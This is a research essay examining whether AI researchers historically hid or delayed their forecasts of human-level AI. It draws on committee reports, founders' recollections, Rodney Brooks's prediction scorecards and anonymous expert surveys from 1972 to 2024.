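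Researchers could call their work machine learning instead of AI without changing their view of when, or whether, human-level machines would arrive. Fear also cannot explain every case in which researchers did not use the AI label. Haigh cites historical research showing that people who worked on pattern recognition had formed a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools, so they had no AI label to drop. IBM's speech-recognition group, which replaced hand-written grammar with statistics, did not regard its work as AI, although the Pentagon had classed its own 1970s speech programme as AI. In 2011, IBM marketed its quiz-playing system Watson as artificial intelligence. Companies and researchers chose names to suit their customers and colleagues.

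Relabelling AI work probably affected how often people mentioned human-level machines, since an engineer who works on "business logic" has no professional reason to bring them up. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He saw researchers retreating into specialised subproblems. This is about as close as the written record comes to a contemporary description of silence about human-level AI, but Brooks was describing research goals, and he attributed the change to traditional AI having stalled.

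### Statements by committees

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers on the field's long-term future. AAAI said the panel would consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes, including machines that reach or surpass human abilities. The members talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

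Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's chairs, summarised the results in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Their interim report gives no date for human-level AI and no probabilities. They described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs did not explain why, but they did mention that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The same text appeared in a book three years later, still called an *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

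The researchers were responding to public fear as much as to hype. AAAI had asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about AI, and the chairs mentioned a forthcoming film, *The Singularity is Near*, as a sign of growing public concern. A prediction of human-level AI could therefore embarrass the field by failing to come true or by frightening people. At the 1984 panel, the journalist Mitch Waldrop had already called exaggerated fears the flip side of exaggerated expectations.

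The statement also left out a disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that proposed reassuring the public, later told a correspondent that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought that nobody should dismiss an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades, and he was trying his hardest to bring one about. McAllester let the correspondent publish this reply, so he can't have been very afraid of being associated with this view. A committee that reports its majority view can leave out forecasts of early progress even if no member understates what they expect.

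About five years after the panel, its co-chair, Selman, looked back on it in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the general sentiment in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings of risk came from outside the field, and the panellists found them alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. If Selman remembered correctly, the scepticism of 2009 was sincere and gave way to technical evidence. That is what one would expect if the researchers had internalised caution or simply misjudged how fast the field would move, and it does not look like shading.

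The panel led to a longer project at Stanford University. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that study to the discussions of 2008–09. The study's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in 2016. Choosing a fixed horizon is a sensible way to keep a committee to claims it can support, but it also means the committee never has to agree on when human-level AI will arrive.

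### Mitchell's four fallacies

By 2021 neural networks had produced a decade of striking results, and Mitchell still expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. She begins with predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020, which had failed, and then describes four mistaken assumptions that she thinks make people overconfident about AI:

- People treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell gives the reception of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example, and repeats an old joke about the first monkey to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon.
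- They assume that whatever humans find easy will be easy for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement takes a person little thought, yet it has been harder to automate than chess.
- They describe programs with words borrowed from the mind and are then misled by the words. Mitchell takes this point from McDermott's 1976 paper, in which he advised programmers to rename a routine called "UNDERSTAND" as "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it understood.
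- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and can exist without a body.

These arguments are about intelligence, and their truth doesn't depend on whether there was ever an AI winter. Mitchell also had technical evidence that neural networks often learned shortcuts that worked on test data but failed elsewhere, and that tiny changes to an image could fool them.

But Mitchell applies the arguments in only one direction. People who misjudge which tasks are hard will probably expect some capabilities too early and others too late. She notes that mathematics, Go and translation were relatively easy for machines. Someone who took her second fallacy seriously could have concluded that AI would reach some intellectual skills well before most people expected, yet she presents it as a source of overconfidence. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, her abstract listed "conversational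 companions" among the long-promised technologies that were proving much harder than many had expected.

She repeats the history of the field that researchers had told one another for decades. She includes an AI winter in the 1970s, which Haigh disputes, and quotes Simon's 1960 sentence without its economic context. She counts Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the overconfident because he predicted in 1961 that something close to a science-fiction robot would emerge within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser, who read other remarks by Shannon from the same period, considers him one of the more sceptical early researchers.

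Mitchell also quotes McDermott's worst case from 1984 and calls it a warning about a cyclical pattern. She leaves out his next sentence, in which he said he did not think it very likely. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), a blog post, recommended the transcript because it described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today". Thirty-five years later, people who had not attended the panel were using the episode to interpret their own boom, and they largely left out the speakers' doubts that a winter would come. Researchers could have become cautious this way without anyone penalising them for a forecast.

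### The collection of published predictions

Texts about hype show what researchers thought of other people's forecasts. For forecasts themselves, the main source is a collection that contractors assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied these predictions, and Muehlhauser later sorted 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI or something like it:

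| Who made the forecast | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| A close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
| Others | 19 | 29% |

(Muehlhauser gives 29 for the last group, but his total of 65 and his statement that the first three groups make up about 70% imply 19.)

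Researchers published very few dates of any kind, and only three of the 65 forecasts come from 1971 to 1992. As a response to the winters, this fits silence better than shading, because researchers who were mainly shading their forecasts would have kept publishing dates, only later ones.

The fall in forecasts is not strong evidence of fear, though. The earliest AI scientists contributed only five forecasts before 1971, and the number fell to three, although the field had grown a great deal in the meantime. All three later forecasts extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. Most researchers did not work that way. A researcher who thinks that human-level AI depends on conceptual breakthroughs may publish no date because she has no method for estimating one.

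John McCarthy seems to have held this view. A 1977 article quoted him as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. Nobody could be embarrassed by such a wide range within a lifetime. He may have been dodging the question, but the range was also a fair description of what anyone knew. As a forecast, it gives the public almost no information, much like the uninformative messages in the economists' models. It is not among the collection's three entries for the period.

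Kruel's interviews suggest that researchers would often give a date when asked. The interviews supplied more than a third of the collection and included people as different as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. Those who gave dates did so under their own names, so fear of looking foolish did not stop them. Some may never have had occasion to give a date before. But published interviews cannot show how many people would have refused, and these took place two decades after the slump began.

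The search may have skewed the sample. MIRI created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the same futurist circle that supplied 18 of the forecasts. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. In his own reading, he found several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the collection. The apparent lack of forecasts by AI researchers between 1971 and 1992 may therefore partly reflect where people looked.

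AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has argued that published predictions are probably biased toward early dates, because people who expect human-level AI in a century have little reason to write that down, while those who expect it soon have something urgent to say and may build a career or a book around it. Muehlhauser suggests something similar about the sceptics of the 1960s. A fear of hype would have the opposite effect by keeping some people quiet, so the net bias depends on which effect is larger.

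Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 20 years and 80 expect it later. If a fifth of the first group and a twentieth of the second publish their forecasts, the record contains four early forecasts and four late ones, making the field look much bolder than it is. If fear of hype then cuts the early group's publication rate to a twentieth, one early forecast and four late ones remain, and the record matches what the researchers believe. Published dates would be later than private beliefs only if researchers with early expectations became *less* willing to publish than their more sceptical colleagues.

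The collection does not show whether that happened, because it includes only people who published. A survey that asked everyone would have avoided this problem, but Muehlhauser knows of no survey of experts on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005, when the memory of failed promises should have influenced them most.

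## First-hand accounts of the price of bold and cautious forecasts

Several founders of AI companies say that other researchers thought them odd, or avoided them, for talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Their recollections are the most direct evidence that bold predictions hurt researchers' standing among their peers. But these accounts come from people who succeeded, and most concern the goal of building AGI rather than predictions of when it would arrive.

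### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He told TIME in 2023 that he had held the forecast for more than two decades and still did. For most of that time the majority of AI researchers dismissed it, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction," Legg said. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023.

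Legg gives the clearest account of researchers disapproving of a forecast date, but their disapproval seems to have done him little harm. He began a doctorate in 2003 and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". Most of the field found such ideas strange, but a small community rewarded them, and he won a $10,000 prize from an organisation that took such machines seriously. By 2009 he had a research post at University College London.

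Legg was also open about his forecast, and in a 2011 interview he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He added that the study of AGI's risks would stay on the fringe until people took the prospect of AGI in their lifetimes more seriously, and that the main obstacle was cultural rather than financial. Because he said this before he was famous, it is better evidence of the mood at the time than his 2023 recollections.

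At the end of 2011 Legg made a bolder prediction, that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language rather than have them programmed in, and it would solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs had learned rudimentary versions of these abilities, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closer in 2022. Although Legg had publicly predicted an advance too early, he remained DeepMind's chief scientist.

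His 2028 forecast may also have changed in ways the number doesn't show. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises a later interview in which Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028 to an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, covering even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after that. The 2011 question was only about "human-level" intelligence, which could mean either, so the forecast has become easier to fulfil only if the question meant full AGI.

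Legg told TIME that he often brought up AGI with job applicants because many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know whether applicants were comfortable thinking beyond the state of the art. An applicant to DeepMind could therefore make a worse impression by scoffing at AGI than by believing in it. If companies like DeepMind attracted the people who expected AGI early, this selection would have left the researchers elsewhere more sceptical on average, even if none of them hid a belief.

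### Altman's recollections

*Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Altman as saying that when he wanted to start an AGI effort in 2014, "people were afraid to talk to me". He recalled that pursuing AGI could get a person cancelled. Ilya Sutskever had a considerable reputation to lose, having helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous. Yet when Altman tracked him down at a conference and pitched the idea in a hallway, Sutskever agreed to meet him for dinner, and he later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

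In the same interview, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI* (2025), Altman described the hostility as an advantage. The interviewer asked how OpenAI had hired so many top researchers, often for much less money than its competitors offered. Altman answered that its pitch was simply to come and build AGI. He said this was so "heretical" that it filtered out 99% of the world and left only the talented, original thinkers.

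The two recollections are compatible, because a new laboratory needs only a few dozen recruits and can do well even if nearly everyone else stays away. But Altman had reasons to exaggerate the field's hostility, since it makes OpenAI's founders look braver and its first employees more exceptional. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Future Under Sam Altman and Donald Trump* (2025) also explains that OpenAI had invited the interviewer to spend a few days with Altman and wanted to correct the record on some things.

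Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, may have felt a similar unease. An article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a talk he gave at a conference in San Francisco in August 2010. He began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". The writer thought he looked as though he had just realised he was saying his ambition out loud, but he may have paused for another reason.

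Altman and Hassabis were talking about an AGI project, which colleagues could have avoided because they thought AGI was far off, but also because they found the idea vague, dangerous or associated with cranks. Altman also once said OpenAI would build AGI by 2025, and QOSHE's *Be Wary of Sam Altman’s AI Doublespeak* (2025) reports his admission that the date was "totally random". So at least one bold forecast from these years was the kind of hype that cautious researchers complained about. It did not stop investors from valuing OpenAI at about $157 billion by January 2025. Altman has since said, in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, that the industry, himself included, was too ambitious about timelines.

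*Diary of a Doomer* is a memoir posted on the forum LessWrong by someone who was not one of the field's famous founders. While taking Hinton's online course, the author was amazed at what neural networks could already do, and felt deceived despite knowing that nobody had lied. Only a handful of groups worked on deep learning then, and people who joined early had an advantage because the field soon became much more competitive. The episode suggests that a student could pick up the field's low expectations of neural networks from what teachers left out, though the memoir does not describe anyone being punished for a forecast.

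Legg and Altman describe being ridiculed and avoided, but neither mentions losing a job, grant or paper. Other people may have suffered such losses without any public record of them, because *TIME* or Bloomberg would be much less likely to interview a doctoral student who left the field after talking too freely about AGI. Successful founders may exaggerate the hostility they met, but the published accounts may also leave out its worst effects.

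### What the errors cost

Forecasters' mistakes are another test of the penalty, because their wrong predictions and later careers are both public. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software got better at reading scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, so his bold error, like Herbert Simon's about chess, evidently did not ruin his career.

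Predictions about self-driving cars caused more worry because they came from companies with large budgets. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, published in 2018, lists three of them. Tesla's Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018, while General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. The article warned that such predictions might have serious consequences for the whole field, and quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Facebook's director of AI, who blamed earlier winters on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver". It recommended "calculated silence" and hard work to prevent another winter, though this was a journalist's advice, not a grant committee's.

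All three dates passed without the promised cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), describes what happened next. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until one dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise a year later. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front seat of each. Musk kept setting dates despite his earlier miss. In October he promised 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November he reduced this to a doubling of the fleet. The AI winter that people feared in 2018 did not follow, and at the start of 2026 Brooks was complaining about "massive investments" in AI and robotics.

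Overcautious predictions are harder to find because fewer of them include a date. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People often cite this as an example of complacency. Ng meant that the problem was too distant to work on, but he did not say how distant, so nobody could later show how many years off he was. He therefore risked much less embarrassment than Musk, even if observers judge overcautious and overbold predictions equally harshly.

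Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gave more reasoning for his cautious forecast. Popular Science quotes him as saying in 2018 that self-driving cars could launch in the early 2020s only if safety drivers had to intervene at least 60% less often each year. According to the article, the actual improvement was 20% in some years and less than 10% in others, which might delay the cars by decades. The arithmetic is sound, since five years of 60% reductions would remove about 99% of interventions, and reductions of 20% a year would take about 20 years to do the same. But by 2025, Google's sister company Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in five American cities. It could launch before its cars could drive everywhere unaided because it limited where they went and employed people to help them remotely. The measured trend was a fair reason for caution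 and is enough to explain Moore's forecast without a fear of hype.

None of these speakers suffered much for being wrong in either direction, but they were all senior and had money or reputation to spare.

### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks tried to make his own errors easy to find. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050, just after he turns 95. He labels an event "NET 2030" if he expects it no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" if he expects it by then, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) if he does not expect it before 2050. He grades past predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic, and leaves the original wording in place.

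By mid-2026, as Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explains, he had graded every prediction dated before 2030, some of them early. This table covers some of those closest to AI, with one about electric cars that started an argument:

| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, from 2023 |
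| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | NET 2032 | Waymo offers taxis that people can summon by app, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Nobody had reliably demonstrated even one |
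| A deployed robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | NET 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. Some took great offence at his prediction about electric cars. Enthusiasts for a technology can evidently punish caution too, so whether forecasters are punished for being bold or for being cautious depends on the audience.

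Brooks's format is better at catching excessive caution than excessive optimism. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event comes too soon, not if it comes late or never. Brooks now considers his predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036, because he only said that the events would not happen sooner. The table for AI and robotics contains 13 NET dates and five BY dates, and three of those five concern growing doubts about deep learning, so the table rarely tests whether he was too optimistic about AI.

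That makes Brooks's record on robots impressive, since many of those predictions could have failed but did not. He judges some of his other predictions more generously. He counts large language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, which is doubtful because they are neural networks produced by deep learning. Brooks admits that in 2018 he had no idea what the next big thing would be, and that as late as 2023 he guessed it would combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning.

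In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo, because people still guide its cars remotely. If such cars don't count as driverless, he can still claim to be right that driverless taxis would arrive no earlier than 2032. A passenger in San Francisco would probably say he was wrong by at least seven years. He relaxed his definition to include Waymo's taxis for his 50-city prediction, which was safe under either definition.

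Some of his other forecasts will take longer to test. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none with a six-year-old's understanding of its own existence before 2050. He published these very late dates under his own name, and explains them by what he has seen since he became a graduate student in AI in January 1976. He bases his estimates on how fast research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment have moved in the past, and thinks other people go wrong by assuming that all three move at the same speed. Whether his forecasts are too cautious depends on whether the next decades resemble the last five.

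In 2018, Brooks nearly published a prediction of when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200. He has explained that he held back because he decided he knew too little about the market, so fear of looking foolish does not account for every unpublished forecast.

The press treated his warnings kindly. In January 2024 he wrote that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", and the Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented him as the person to put the industry's promises in perspective. The winter had not arrived two years later, when he thought popular hype was at its peak. But he had said only that it might, and a warning phrased that way does its author almost no harm when it does not come true.

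*AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter Brooks chaired in a report on AI research, shows that many of his colleagues were also more worried about exaggeration. In a survey it reports, 79% of those answering disagreed that the public perception of AI matched reality, and 78% wanted the community to fact-check claims about AI to counter hype. The summary gives support for a repository of predictions, which would catch overcautious forecasts as well as bold ones, as 59%, but the breakdown adds up to 69%. Only about a third of the survey's respondents chose to answer these questions, and they were probably the people most annoyed by hype.

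### Whether the sceptics meant it

Altman explains late forecasts differently. He said at Stanford that a whole generation of researchers had held the field back because they were too confident about what scaling could not do (The Decoder, *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, via Stanford Online). Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. He added that some people tie their identity to a position and cannot let go of it when the data prove them wrong.

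On this account the sceptics believed their late forecasts, and were neither toning down their real views nor keeping quiet about them. Reputation could still make it harder to change their minds later, since it is embarrassing for a scientist to reverse after publicly calling a method hopeless, but the same would be true of someone who had been too bold. Altman is not a neutral source, because OpenAI's business depends on scaling and he was answering critics such as LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end. In The Decoder's report of his remarks, he did not name a project that the sceptics had stopped.

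The sceptics of 2018 did have technical reasons. Popular Science mentions critics who thought progress in deep learning had slowed, and describes image classifiers that could learn to recognise house cats but could not apply what they had learned to a lion. Such reasons are hard to separate from a fear of hype. LeCun, for example, blamed past winters on people who overclaimed, and he also has a technical case against relying on language models alone. Both would lead him to make cautious statements, so readers cannot tell from the statements alone how much each contributed.

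Legg's story is easier to interpret because he remembers Hinton and Bengio thinking that his prediction of human-level AI by about 2028 was itself crazy. If they had privately agreed with it and kept quiet to protect their reputations, they would instead have thought him reckless for saying it in public.

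## Anonymous surveys of AI researchers

Famous founders are a poor guide to what most AI researchers believed. Survey organisers have asked hundreds or thousands of researchers for their forecasts and reported the answers anonymously. If researchers gave late dates even in these surveys, that would be evidence against the idea that they publicly gave later dates than they believed, but not against the idea that fear of hype had changed what they believed.

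Anonymous surveys are an imperfect test of whether fear of hype makes forecasts more cautious. Anonymity protects respondents from looking foolish personally, but they may still want the field to look sober when journalists quote the average. Marinovic and colleagues' worry that forecasters reuse their published numbers matters less here, because few AI researchers had published any. The main surveys also did not collect signed forecasts from the same people, so any comparison with signed forecasts is indirect. The surveys were not designed to detect a fear of hype, and this report's conclusions about it are inferences that the survey papers do not make.

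### The dates from 1972 to 2024

Donald Michie reported a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, taken just before Lighthill's attack on the field. The median forecast for human-level machines fell between 20 and 50 years away, or 1992 to 2022. If the answers were spread evenly within that range, the median was about 40 years. Muehlhauser notes that the survey does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

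For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They set a fairly low bar for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defining it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI.

The next survey, and the most influential, was *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They promised confidentiality, did not mention the subject in the invitation, and received 352 replies (21%). Their definition of HLMI was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it covered every task.

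Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, for example the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% after nine years, in 2025, and 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from the same two conferences in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 people, of whom 20% replied and 296 gave usable forecasts. This time machines only had to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. The 2016 answers, reanalysed with the same method, gave 2058, so three years of progress and an easier definition had not brought the date forward.

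Zhang and colleagues also surveyed the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition. The 49 people whose answers they could match moved their collective forecast from 2062 to 2076. The shift could be due to chance in a sample this small, but it gives no sign that researchers were becoming bolder in private.

The next three surveys reused most of the 2016 questions. In 2022 the organisers contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, and 461 people gave an HLMI forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues extended the 2023 survey to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 researchers to the latest survey in December 2024. They received 2,052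 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 for analysis, but did not publish the results until September 2026.

This table gives the 50% dates from the four surveys. The last two columns concern "full automation of labour", a second way of asking about machines that outperform people at everything:

| Year of survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
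| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

Nobody can yet check the HLMI dates against the outcome. But in 2024, respondents from much the same population as in 2016 gave a date 19 years earlier, so they would consider the 2016 group too cautious. The 2016 respondents answered confidentially and had no grant reviewer to fear, yet their date was later than that of Shane Legg, who had been giving even odds of human-level AI by 2028 under his own name. If researchers shaded their public forecasts toward caution, the confidential date should have been the earlier one.

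The surveys also give little support to the idea that many researchers expected HLMI early but kept quiet about it. They reached many researchers who had published no forecast, and on average these researchers expected HLMI decades later than Legg did. In 2023 the organisers also asked 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about its timing, and only 10% said "a lot". If many researchers had been hiding early forecasts that they thought their colleagues would find absurd, more of them should have chosen that answer. However, ChatGPT had been out for nearly a year by then, and researchers may no longer have felt the need to hide such forecasts.

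The average forecast in 2016 gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Anyone with those beliefs could truthfully tell a journalist either "probably not for decades" or "possibly within ten years", and a fear of hype would make them more likely to say the first. The survey recorded both numbers, so it cannot show which one respondents would have volunteered.

The 1972 answers complicate the case for internalised caution. Researchers then expected human-level machines in about 40 years, and those surveyed in 2016 expected a harder target to take 45. The samples are very different, and Michie's respondents may already have been sobered by the 1960s. Still, if the winters had made the field much more cautious, the forecasts would probably differ more.

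In a survey that Toby Walsh published in 2017, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2065 among roboticists, 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts. The non-experts, who had never learned the field's norms, expected HLMI more than 20 years sooner than either expert group. This gap would be expected if the experts had internalised the field's caution, but they may simply have known more about what machines still could not do.

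### Who is missing from the samples

Between 79% and 90% of the people contacted for the surveys since 2016 did not reply. In 2023 the organisers offered a random pilot group $50, found that this raised the response rate, and extended the offer to everyone. The payment probably drew in people with no strong feelings about the subject. The organisers also checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents and found no differences large enough to matter much.

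The surveys would have missed researchers who did not publish even if everyone invited had responded. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey think their sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues used to draw the sample. Those companies recruited people who took AGI seriously, so the surveys may include too few of the researchers who expect AGI soonest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Either bias would affect the average forecast without making respondents misreport their beliefs.

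A newer poll gives much earlier dates, though it is weaker evidence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers about AGI. About 22% thought it already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. That is far less demanding than doing every job more cheaply, so the definition must explain some of the difference from the 2024 survey.

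### How wording changes the answer

Full automation of labour means that machines outperform people in every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation or something very close to it. Yet in 2023 respondents predicted that full automation would come 69 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two forecasts.

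Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the full automation question did not. Before the full automation question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when society would adopt the machines, although the question was only about when they would be feasible.

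A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. The organisers asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 40 years. Both formats find points on the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second within 34. The second format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2019. Nobody knows which format is more accurate.

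Those differences are as large as any plausible effect of reputation. In the earlier lognormal example, a 3:1 penalty for forecasting too early moved a researcher's forecast from 20 years to 39. Switching from one question format to the other also nearly doubles the forecast. The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still, with 2023 forecasts of 24 and 93 years. A penalty ratio of about 10:1 would be needed to lengthen the researcher's forecast by the same factor.

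It is hard to tell from comparing published forecasts with anonymous surveys whether researchers publicly give later dates than they believe. A researcher who says "2060" in an interview and "2045" on an anonymous form may be hiding their real view in the interview, or may have answered two different questions. A proper test would ask everyone the same question and tell a random half that their names would appear beside their answers.

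The instability also raises doubts about how many respondents had a settled forecast to misreport. In 2016, a third said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive, so they had to make up a date on the spot. Internalised caution could then make a distant year feel like the responsible guess, but so could a lack of other information.

### Milestones that have come due

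In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would reach each of 32 narrower milestones. They counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year. These forecasts are the best way to check for a general norm of caution, because such a norm should make researchers predict dates that are too late for nearly every milestone.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged which milestones AI had reached by February 2023. The survey's respondents had expected AI to reach nine by then, and it had reached ten. Levermore also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore calls fairly good, though it is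 only modestly better than always forecasting 50%.

Levermore also rescored the forecasts with all the dates shifted. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening every wait by the same factor worsened it more, to 0.29. If the researchers had consistently predicted developments too late, earlier dates would have improved their score.

This result warrants some caution. Levermore admits that the judgements were somewhat subjective, and changing the verdicts on two milestones within days of publication moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Levermore also decided not to update the verdicts for GPT-4, which came out two weeks later. The timing creates a further bias, because forecasts that are too late take longer to be proven wrong; a forecast of 2050, for example, could still look accurate in February 2023.

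This table shows six milestones from different domains. The dates come from adding the median number of years to the middle of 2016:

| Milestone | Date forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon, beat top players in a result published in July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark in March 2020 |
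| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | No program had done it by the start of 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Researchers surveyed in late 2023 still placed it in the future |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | ChatGPT was writing competent school essays by the end of 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 papers |

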